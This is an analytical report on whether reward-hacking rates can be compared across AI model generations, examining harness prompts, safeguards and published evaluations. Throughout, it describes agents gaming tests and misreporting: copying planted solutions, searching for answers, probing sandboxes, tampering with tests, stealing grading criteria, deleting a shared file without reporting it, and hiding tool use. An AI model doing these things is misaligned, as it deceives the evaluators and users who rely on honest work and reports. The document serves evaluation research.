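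Sometimes the provider changes which model answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would be told.

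Benchmarks contain more of the flagged subjects than ordinary use does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis saw Opus 4.8 take over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, and the switch could come in the middle of a task. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with the work of both models.

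If a share f of the tasks falls back completely, the measured hack rate is

R = (1 − f) × R(Fable 5) + f × R(Opus 4.8)

where each rate on the right is for the tasks that the model actually handled. If Opus 4.8 is also the previous model in the trend, the blend pulls the two points together. With f at 35%, and with each model hacking equally often on flagged and unflagged tasks, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.5.

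On the API, by contrast, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the tester had enabled the fallback. A refused task contains no hack, so counting refusals as clean runs lowers the measured hacking rate. If Fable 5 hacked in 20% of the tasks it attempted and the API refused 35% of all tasks, the measured rate would be 13%. Counting refusals as failures also lowers measured task success. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93% with the fallback and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

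These rules keep changing. Anthropic's current support page covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and lists some requests that the classifiers block without fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. If a tester asks the agent to print its full reasoning so a judge can read it, a newer model might therefore refuse even though an older one complied.

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that would not have appeared in any log. According to its system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop advanced language models, without telling the user or switching to another model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within about a day, after protests from researchers and developers. Some reward hacking tests ask agents to train machine-learning models. If the safeguard had affected such a test, it could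 have made the honest work harder, and so increased the need for an exploit, without the tester being able to tell.

Some evaluators avoid classifiers by arranging special access. OpenAI confirms that AISI turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity classifiers to measure its underlying ability. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra obeys restrictions, and ran those tests without the released product's safeguards. Rates from such tests are suitable for tracking trends in the models themselves, but an outside tester who repeats them through the public API may get refusals where AISI or OpenAI recorded a hack.

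## How much do system prompts and task instructions change the rate?

An agent repairing `is_prime` gets instructions from several sources. The model's provider may add standing instructions, and the harness developers usually write a system prompt about editing files, running tests and deciding when to stop. The tester may add a rule, such as a ban on looking up solutions, and the task's designer writes the request. Changing any of these can alter the hack rate, so the rate can shift even when the task text stays the same.

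Some instructions come from files the tester may have forgotten about. According to OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, Codex looks for files named `AGENTS.md` in the user's settings folder and in the project, and inserts their contents before the user's request. If such a file on the test computer holds personal coding preferences, those preferences become part of the test.

### Default prompts change with the models

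Developers often rewrite a harness's default prompt when they release a model. OpenAI's *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)* records a change to the Codex prompt. The old prompt already asked the agent to keep going until it had resolved the request. The new one also asked it to try to resolve any blockers itself and persevere even when tool calls failed. OpenAI likely added this because it found that GPT-5.1 could give answers too brief to be complete, and advised developers to stress persistence.

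The instructions about testing also changed. In modes where the agent works without asking for approval, the old prompt told it to run tests on its own initiative. The new prompt allows it to do so, and adds that if it is unable to run tests, it must still do its best to complete the task. In the strictest mode, where the agent may never ask for permission, both versions tell it to persist and "work around constraints". A tester who runs hundreds of tasks unattended is likely to use that mode.

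Pressure to persist could increase hacking, since GPT-5 cheated much less in ImpossibleBench when it could stop and ask for help. Other lines could reduce it, such as those in the *Codex Prompting Guide*'s prompt that tell the agent to avoid risky shortcuts and "messy hacks just to get the code to work". OpenAI gives no hack rates for any of these prompts, so the net effect is unknown. The guide also suggests giving the model more autonomy in evaluations than in ordinary use, so a tester who follows it will not be testing the prompt most users have.

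Anthropic made a similar change when it released Claude Code 2.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) finds that Anthropic cut the system prompt from 188 lines to 169. The deleted lines included an instruction to verify solutions with tests where possible. The article suggests that Anthropic had trained this behaviour into the model and no longer needed the line. If so, an older model run in version 2.0 would lose the instruction without having had the training.

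Claude Code's version number does not fully identify its prompt. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, an archive of text extracted from the program, covers 216 versions up to June 2026. The latest version contains more than 500 pieces of text, many of which the program adds to the prompt only in certain environments or configurations. After the problems with the 25-word limit in April 2026, Anthropic told its developers to restrict model-specific prompt changes to the model they were written for. Two models run in the same version of Claude Code may therefore get different instructions.

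That limit also shows how easily a tester can miss the effect of one line. Anthropic tested the limit for several weeks and found no problem. When it later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A provider can also change its own prompt without renaming the model. Willison points out that Anthropic publishes past versions of its chat prompts, including two for Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025 and January 2026.

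### METR's trial with o3

In 2025 METR tested whether clearer instructions would stop OpenAI's o3 from reward hacking. The task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting weights close to those of a reference model. An agent can skip the training by copying the reference model.

METR added one of four instructions to the task and ran each version 20 times. It counted a run as hacking if o3 described a plan to hack in its first response. Rogero reprints the results:

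| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of three runs, from 16 to 19. The 95% interval for this change extends from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 35, so the trial does not show that the instruction backfired. It also cannot rule out that the other instructions helped, because the interval for the two that gave 70% includes a fall of more than 35 points. The trial does show that o3 still planned to hack in most runs, whichever instruction it received.

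*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, found wording that worked better. With the original instructions, a language model judged that o3 had hacked in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced hacking to three runs in ten. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. o3 also cheated much less under the strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench, so METR's result does not establish that o3 ignored instructions in general.

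### Twenty-two models under three prompts

A much larger experiment than METR's comes from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 of Cybench's hacking puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. All the models used the same harness, with web search and a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Each model attempted each task once under each of three system prompts:

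- **Baseline:** no rule about cheating.
- **Standard:** solve the challenge legitimately, do not read the flag from the test's own files, and do not search the internet for the answer.
- **Severe:** a longer list of banned actions, with a warning that the evaluation is monitored and that any of them means automatic failure.

There were 1,518 runs in total. A language model judged every record, a program searched for suspicious commands the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. A run counted as hacking if the agent tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. Searching for a published solution counted, even if the search returned nothing.

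The average hack rate was 33.0% under the baseline prompt, 18.6% under the standard one and 8.5% under the severe one. The baseline prompt didn't forbid agents from using their search tool to find solutions, so part of the drop may come from the other prompts clarifying what the tester wanted. The severe prompt differs from the standard one in both its threat and its list, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes.

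Honest solutions rose from 132 under the baseline prompt to 174 under the severe one, although total passes fell from 210 to 185. On the `frog-waf` task, all six baseline passes involved cheating, while five of the six passes under the severe prompt were honest. Some models could evidently find honest solutions to tasks they would otherwise have cheated on.

The prompt can also affect how many runs are usable. Under the standard prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages and often did nothing. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded all 23, leaving 1,495 runs. If they had counted those runs as clean, Grok would have seemed to respond very well to the rule.

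The full paper does not support the claim, made in a shorter article with the same title (Kouremetis, 2026), that anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four models. The paper estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks in 23 by chance, and it attributes most of the increases to this variation. The largest increase was for Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 tasks under the baseline prompt and 16 under the standard one. That increase coincided with unusually long sessions and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

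The type of hacking changed as well. Between the baseline and severe prompts, the number of runs where the agent cheated by web search fell from 161 to 25, while the number where it probed its own sandbox for flags or test files rose from 15 to 20. The fall in web searches is far too large to be chance, but the rise in probing could be. Still, seven models probed only under the severe prompt, so some may have switched from web search to probing, perhaps because the prompt listed places to look. A trend based only on web searches would miss such a switch.

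One run by Qwen 3.6 Plus shows that a rule can delay a hack without preventing it. After about 145 messages of honest work under the severe prompt, the model searched for the challenge by name, found a published solution and noted that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it opened the solution and used it to get the flag. With a lower step limit, the run would have counted as a failure instead of a hack.

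### The same models, opposite trends

The Dreadnode results include several models from the same developers, so they can be read as short trends. The table gives the share of the 23 tasks on which each model tried to cheat.

| Model | Baseline | Standard | Severe | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
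| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.6% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, hacking more than doubled with no rule but fell by more than two-thirds under the standard rule. The average over the three prompts hardly changed, which hides both trends. GPT-5.5 hacked less than GPT-5.4 under every prompt.

Each percentage is based on only 23 runs, and the fall under the standard prompt was from seven tasks to two. The contrast between the two Opus trends is stronger evidence. The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 was 57 percentage points higher under the baseline prompt than under the standard one, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 91 points if the runs are independent. That interval does not account for selecting the most striking model family, so the result needs repeating with more runs.

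### Naming some exploits and not others

Testers can ban only the exploits they know about. To test how much that matters, Roth and colleagues added four warnings to the tasks in which they had planted solutions and tests in a folder called `admin/`. The first mentioned only a vulnerability, and the second only an information leak. The third banned files containing solutions or tests, and the fourth banned reading the folder by name. Each rate comes from 85 to 89 runs.

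| Model | No warning | Vulnerability | Information leak | Solution and test files | `admin/` folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The vaguest warning roughly halved the hack rates of four models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, although the 95% interval (about −3 to +27 points) includes no change. Even if Gemini's true rate did not change, the warning greatly altered the comparison between models. Gemini's hack rate was 3 points higher than GLM-5.2's without a warning and 35 points higher with one.

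Agents sometimes read a rule narrowly. After the warning about an information leak, Claude Opus 5 consulted a planted solution to get its method, which it treated as distinct from the answer. When told not to read the contents of `admin/`, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder and reasoned that running them was not reading them. Such narrow readings may be why banning a named folder did not always work better than banning a kind of file.

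The low rates under the specific bans may also overstate how well the bans worked, because the file monitors would miss an agent that obeyed the ban but used another exploit. Roth and colleagues argue that the vague warnings are more realistic, because a tester who knew about an exploit could remove it. Terminal-Bench 3 tells agents not to cheat or use online solutions. The unmodified tasks that Roth and colleagues took from version 2.1 had no such warning, so a trend that spans both versions could show a large fall in hacking caused by the new instruction.

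The studies also put their rules in different places. Both METR and Roth and colleagues added them to the task, while Dreadnode added them to the system prompt. Some developers train models to give system prompts priority, but Kouremetis and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues in which models did not reliably do so. Testers should therefore treat moving a rule from one place to the other as a change of setup.

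### One prompt or several?

Using the same prompt for every model removes one source of drift, but the resulting trend holds only for that prompt. A fair comparison of the Opus models would have shown a steep rise in hacking under Dreadnode's baseline prompt and a fall under the standard prompt. BAITBENCH and ImpossibleBench also found that the same change in wording affects some models more than others.

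A strict prompt also has the disadvantage of pushing most rates towards zero. When Roth and colleagues banned solution and test files, four of their five models hacked in 0% to 3.4% of runs, too few to rank them confidently. A trend measured under such a ban could look flat for years even if the models' behaviour without it changed a great deal.

Testing several prompts doesn't have to take more runs. Suppose a tester has 300 runs per model and the hack rate is about 20%. Putting all the runs under one prompt gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Splitting them equally between three prompts raises the standard error for each prompt to about 4 points, but the average over all three is still about as precise as before. The tester also learns whether the trend depends on the wording.

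The spread across prompts is more useful than the average, which depends on the mix of prompts and can hide opposite trends, as it did for Opus. A tester should choose the prompts before seeing any results, use the same ones for every model and plot a separate line for each prompt. A reasonable minimum is one prompt with no warning and one with a general instruction to solve the task as intended. The gap between these two lines is also worth tracking because it measures how much the instruction reduces a model's hacking.

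If an evaluation can use only one prompt, the general instruction is probably better. It leaves less doubt about whether a shortcut was allowed, and it does not tell the model where to find one. In Roth and colleagues' tests, hack rates under the vaguest warning were still between 12% and 60%, high enough to distinguish some of the models.

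## Do published comparisons of model generations hold the setup fixed?

Several organisations have published hack rates or related figures for successive models. Their tables and appendices often give enough detail to tell which settings stayed the same between models, and therefore how much of a trend could come from the setup.

### Cursor's open and sealed tests

Cursor sells coding agents and develops its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), Jain reported Cursor's tests of coding models and concluded that reward hacking is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models than in older ones.

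The main evidence is the gap between a model's scores in two harnesses. In the standard harness, an agent could reach the web and the project's commit history, either of which might contain the programmers' fix. The strict harness replaced the history with a single commit before the agent started and limited network access to approved sources of software packages. A model that scores much lower in the strict harness has probably been relying on leaked fixes.

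The table gives the gap in percentage points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bugs in several programming languages. Jain lists Claude Opus 4.6 at only two effort levels.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Medium | – | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| High | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Xhigh | – | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Max | 0.3 | 4.3 | 9.1 |

Opus 4.8 had a larger gap than Opus 4.7 at all five levels, so the choice of level does not explain the direction of the change. It does strongly affect the size of the change. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the gap grew by 8.9 points at max but only 2.9 points at high. The level also affects when the change seems to happen. At high, nearly all of the growth came between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, while at max more than half came between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

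Jain's headline figures for Opus 4.8 are from the max effort level. A tester who compared Opus 4.7 at xhigh with Opus 4.8 at high could have reported the opposite trend, because the gap is 5.1 points for Opus 4.7 and 3.8 for Opus 4.8 at those levels. Tools that set different default levels for different models, as Claude Code does, could cause this mismatch by accident.

Jain gives no run counts or error margins for these scores. If each score came from 300 independent attempts, the 95% margin on the change in the gap from one model to another would be about 9 points. The gap's growth from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 at max would then be borderline significant, and its growth from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would be well within the margin. The real margins are probably narrower, because each model attempted the same tasks in both harnesses.

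SWE-bench Pro provides stronger evidence, with a gap of under 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 at max. Cursor individually examined 731 Opus 4.8 runs on this benchmark. With that many attempts per score, the margin would be less than 7 points even if the attempts were independent.

That examination also shows that the gap is a poor substitute for a hack rate. An auditing agent read the 731 records without knowing which runs had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks in the standard harness, so by the auditor's count it both retrieved the fix and passed on about 55% of all tasks. Sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14.1 points, so if the auditor was right, Opus 4.8 could have solved most of those tasks without the leak.

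A model that looks up fixes for bugs it could repair itself will therefore hack often but have a small gap. Opus 4.6 may have looked up few fixes, or many that it did not need. Jain gives no audit results for Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Running the same auditor on both models' records would produce actual hack rates to compare.

The gap can also be too large. An agent might read a project's earlier commits to learn why a function exists, or look up a library's documentation, and the strict harness prevents both. A newer model that makes better use of such help would lose more points without it, even if it were no more inclined to hack.

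Sealing the history and the network does not remove every clue that a fix exists. One SWE-bench Multilingual task comes from a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but Cursor's sandbox image dated from after the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began to search for the fix. Installing an older copy of jq in the sandbox would have removed the clue without changing the task. The gap also depends on the prompt. Jain notes that models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

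Cursor's own results include exceptions to the general claim about newer models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the gap on SWE-bench Multilingual shrank slightly, from 3.8 to 3.4 points at xhigh and from 3.5 to 2.6 at high. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points, although it scored well below Opus 4.8 in both harnesses. Cursor has a commercial reason to criticize public benchmarks because it promotes a private one, but it gained nothing by publishing Composer's gap. Its data support a narrower claim, that the scores of recent Claude Opus models depend more on open access than those of Opus 4.6 did.

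### EvilGenie's common harness

EvilGenie, by contrast, found that hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though it found no significant trend across all the models tested. Gabor and colleagues put each of 154 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench in a folder with a file of test cases, which the agent could read and edit. They counted it as hacking if the agent wrote the expected answers into its solution or tampered with the tests, even if the attempt failed. In the version revised in May 2026, they ran ten models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5.5, in Inspect's basic agent harness.

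Every model had the same time limit and the same tools for running commands, running Python and editing files, but the newest OpenAI and Claude models had different reasoning settings from their predecessors. GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort, while the earlier OpenAI reasoning models ran at high effort. Opus 4.7 also ran at medium effort, while the earlier Claude reasoning models had 32,000 thinking tokens. More effort raised hacking on average in controlled tests, so these settings could have made the newest models look better.

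The difference in settings probably did not cause the fall in hacking among Claude models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked far more than the other models on ordinary puzzles, and Gabor and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Sonnet 4.5. Both models had the same thinking budget, so the drop had already happened before the series reached Opus 4.7, which used a different setting. A change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would be harder to interpret, because the model and the effort level changed together.

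The lack of an overall trend is weak evidence that hacking stayed constant. On most puzzles the hack rates were so low that a single run could change a model's rank. A model that never hacked in 145 runs could still have a true rate of about 2%, and models in a series could differ by that much without the benchmark detecting it.

A fixed set of puzzles also becomes easier with each generation, so newer models need exploits less often. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out that hacking has merely moved to harder tasks. Their tests of native harnesses, which cover one model per developer, illustrate the problem. They separated nine ambiguous puzzles, whose tests could reject a valid answer, from the other 145. On those 145, the results for two of the agents were:

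| | GPT-5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, honest solutions | 112 | 61 |
| Hacks | 1 | 3 |
| Hacks as a share of all puzzles | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Hacks as a share of puzzles without a correct, honest solution | 3.0% | 3.6% |

Sonnet 4 hacked three times as often as GPT-5 overall (three hacks against one), but nearly all of that difference disappears on the puzzles that each model did not solve properly. These counts are too small to establish anything about the two models, but they illustrate how a hack rate can fall between generations even if models behave the same when they are stuck.

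The same two models also allow a rough comparison of harnesses. GPT-5 hacked at similar rates in Codex and in Inspect's harness. Sonnet 4 hacked at similar rates in Claude Code and in Inspect's harness on the ordinary puzzles, but more often in Inspect's harness on the ambiguous ones.

Those comparisons changed more than the harness. GPT-5 ran at medium effort in Codex and at high effort in Inspect. The test script stopped after one failure in the native harnesses but allowed up to three in Inspect, so an agent there could see more of the expected answers each time it ran the tests. To detect reward hacking, the researchers used five judge models and a set of tests hidden from the agent for the native harnesses, but one judge and no hidden tests for Inspect. They warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Similar rates could mean that the harness made little difference,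 or that several differences cancelled out.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Many of the models in Cursor's and EvilGenie's tests are no longer the newest. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, with a reward hacking benchmark that includes 20 models, some released only weeks before. Each model works through 25 scenarios. Its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

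Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Scores for some of the models were:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
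|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The headline scores are presented without the harness or effort level used, and Gray Swan describes its methods on separate pages. Treating the scores as a trend requires knowing both the harness and the effort level.

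The table includes one close pair of generations, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the score fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between them. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the fall is statistically significant as long as the margin of error for Opus 5 is less than about 9 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the main alternative to a real change in the model would be a change in the setup.

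The Gemini scores are less suitable for a trend. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score of all, and the Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. But Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster models, so Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon could differ in size as well as generation. Comparing models of the same class across generations would avoid this.

Averaging over scenarios also makes a low score sensitive to the details of one scenario. With 25 scenarios, a model that cheated in every run of one and never in the others would score 4%, close to the scores of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If Gray Swan repaired one flawed scenario between two releases, the newer model's score could fall by as much as 4 points from that change alone. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which protects the trend from one source of drift but makes others harder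 for outsiders to detect. It publishes a changelog and pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Astra's very low score does not mean that it rarely exploits loopholes elsewhere. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which Astra was told to play chess as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine available in the environment in all 20 games, without mentioning it in its final answer. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. When the prompt linked to a definition that limited ability to the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games. That change is too large to be chance, though Hoang may have tested an earlier version of Astra than Gray Swan did.

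The chess result suggests that ambiguous instructions could be a problem for any tracker of this kind. The reward hacking rate in such a scenario can be near 100% with one wording and near zero with another, and two generations may interpret the same wording differently. That would be a real difference between the models, but as much in how they interpret a sentence as in their willingness to cheat.

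### Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's cards have included reward hacking tests since at least Claude 4, but the tests have changed, so a trend drawn from successive cards does not hold the setup fixed.

The table combines results from two cards. Gabor and colleagues discuss the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Reward Hacking* summarizes the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

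| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| | **Sonnet 4** | **Sonnet 4.5** |
| Coding tasks prone to hacking, by hidden tests | 5% | 1% |
| The same tasks, by classifier | 14% | 1% |
| | **Opus 4.6** | **Mythos Preview** |
| Impossible coding tasks, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding tasks, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
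| Impossible computer-use tasks, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The later model has the lower rate in every row. The increase down the columns, from 1% for Sonnet 4.5 to 45% for Opus 4.6, does not show that reward hacking became more common, because the two rates come from different sets of tasks. An honest agent can pass the first set but not the second. The name of the first set, "reward hacking prone coding tasks v2", implies that Anthropic had already replaced an earlier version.

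Within a single card, the size of the improvement still depends on the method. From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the hacking rate fell by 4 points when measured with hidden tests and by 13 points when measured with Anthropic's hacking classifier. On the impossible coding tasks, Mythos Preview's hacking rate was 7.5 points lower than Opus 4.6's when neither had an added instruction and 17.5 points lower when both did. On the computer-use tasks, the difference was 10.7 points under the neutral prompt and 27.8 points under the anti-hacking prompt.

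Some of these differences may be partly noise. All four rates for the impossible coding tasks are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 runs per rate. If there were 40, the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% is a difference of three runs, and even the fall from 37.5% to 20.0% would not be statistically significant by itself.

A system card's comparison also depends on when the older model was run. Anthropic could have kept the harness, limits and judge the same by rerunning Opus 4.6 when it tested Mythos Preview. If it instead copied the Opus 4.6 figure from the older card, the difference between the two models' figures would include the effect of any changes to the setup since then. Readers therefore need to know the date of each run as well as the name of each model.

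Outsiders have little way to check Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 comparison. Gabor and colleagues point out that Anthropic has not released the tasks, says very little about its classifier and gives no evidence of how accurate the detection methods are. It is also unclear whether the 5% for Sonnet 4 is a share of all runs or only of runs that passed the visible tests. That choice roughly doubles the rate in EvilGenie, where Sonnet 4 passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one in 4.2% of all runs, or 8.7% of the runs that passed the visible tests.

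The definition of a hack matters even more. When GPT-5 judged Sonnet 4's solutions in EvilGenie, it marked 4.5% as hacks in the strict sense. The figure rose to 25.3% when it included heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs correctly but returns zero for all large ones because zero is usually right. If a developer's classifier started or stopped counting such solutions between two cards, the trend could change more than it would from a new model.

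A system card can also misstate the setup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave a limit of one million tokens for one test. Six days after publication, the company corrected the card to say there was no limit. Anthropic (2026) made a similar correction to the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The original text described a change in the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published scores came from runs made before that change. A tester who relied on either original description to repeat the test on a newer model would have unknowingly changed the setup.

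### METR's rates by model

METR tests models from several developers and often reports how much they cheated. Its results are useful for studying individual models, but the tasks and the way of reporting have varied:

- **GPT-5, August 2025.** METR found hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%, on two sets of tasks called RE-Bench and HCAST, according to Gabor and colleagues.
- **Claude Opus 4.6, February to March 2026.** The model attempted to hack in about 80% of runs on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, as Rogero recounts. It tried several elaborate ways to steal the grading criteria from the test software.
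- **GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026.** On METR's Time Horizon suite of software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated in the same harness.

A trend line from 2.3% to 80% would mostly reflect the difference between the tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 also counts attempts. The tasks came from an early version of MirrorCode, so later versions may allow different exploits.

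Even the 2.3% for GPT-5 combines two sets of tasks, so it depends on how many runs come from each. Suppose a model hacks in 10% of runs on one set and 1% on the other. The combined rate is 2.1% with 100 runs on the first set and 700 on the second, but 5.5% with 400 runs on each. An evaluator who changes the mix between models has to report a separate rate for each set to keep the comparison valid.

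METR's figures for GPT-5 also show why human review must stay the same from one model to the next. Gabor and colleagues report that a judge model in METR's study missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the clean runs. If GPT-5 hacked in 18 of the 789 runs, a judge with those error rates would catch 15 of those 18 and also flag about 35 clean runs. The hack rate based on the judge alone would be about 6.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Someone who checked every flagged run for one model but not for the next could report a roughly threefold rise in hacking when the rate had not changed.

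The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is the best suited to comparing models because it is limited to one harness. However, readers cannot tell from a rank how far Sol was ahead of the next model, or whether the models had equal reasoning effort. The rank may also depend on what the setup allowed. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests. A setup that accepts only a final submission would rule out that exploit, and Sol's lead over a model that hacks in other ways could shrink. Rogero adds that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

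METR disclosed its 2026 changes to the Time Horizon tasks and evaluation software, so readers can tell that GPT-5's hack rate from August 2025 and any rate measured after the update come from different setups. But readers can't use those disclosures to correct hack rates for the change, because METR compared the old and new software by task success.

### What each comparison pins

| Comparison | Same for the models compared | Different or uncertain | What the evidence supports |
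|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Tasks, open and sealed conditions, named effort levels | Amount of thinking at each level, legitimate use of the web and history | Scores of recent Opus models depend more on open access than those of Opus 4.6 |
| Gabor and colleagues | Puzzles, harness, tools, time limit | Reasoning effort, need for an exploit | Hacking on these puzzles fell from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 |
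| Gray Swan | Scenarios, scoring rule | Harness and effort, which the headline scores omit; model size | Large differences between current models, and a fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 if their setups matched |
| Anthropic's system cards | Test and prompts within a card | Tests between cards, date of the older model's runs | A fall within each of two cards, of uncertain size |
| METR's reports | Harness, in the ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks and evaluation software between reports | Sol's high rank in one harness, but no trend in rates across the three reports |

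## What must be versioned and pinned?

To run a 2027 model in a 2026 setup, a tester must be able to rebuild that setup. Pinning a setting means fixing its exact value so that it can't change between tests. Versioning means giving every changed setup a new label so that nobody confuses its results with those from the old one.

A name is often not enough to pin something. For example, the maintainers of a container image (the packaged files and programs from which a sandbox starts) can change its contents without changing its name. A hash avoids this problem because it is a short code computed from a file's contents, so changing one character of the file changes the hash. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends identifying images by hash and recording the environment's version with each score.

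### The record for one test

The table is a record for the `is_prime` test, with invented entries and shortened hashes. The third column shows which steps of a hack each field mainly affects, from whether the exploit is available to whether the evaluator detects its use.

| Field | Entry for `is_prime` | Steps affected | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | `model-b-2026-10-14`, run November 9–10, 2026 | All | Dated identifier, or hash of the weights |
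| Task files | Commit `7c1e` | Open, needs | Commit hash |
| Harness code | Version 2.3.1, commit `a41f`, no local edits | Finds, carries out | Commit hash, lock file |
| Tools | `bash`, `view`, `edit` | Finds, carries out | Saved names, descriptions and schemas |
| Image and packages | `9b0d`, Python 3.12.4, pytest 8.2.0 | Open, needs | Image hash, lock file |
| File permissions | Agent can write to `test_primes.py` | Open | Saved listing, checked by script |
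| Network | No access | Open, finds | Saved rules; recorded responses if access is allowed |
| Prompts | System prompt, task text, no `AGENTS.md` | Chooses | Saved text of the first full request |
| Inference settings | High effort, temperature unset | Needs, finds, chooses | Explicit values, log of tokens used |
| Limits | 50 turns, 200,000 tokens in total, 30 minutes on the clock | Needs, finds, carries out | Saved configuration file |
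| Attempts | 100 separate runs, one submission each | Needs, chooses | Saved configuration file |
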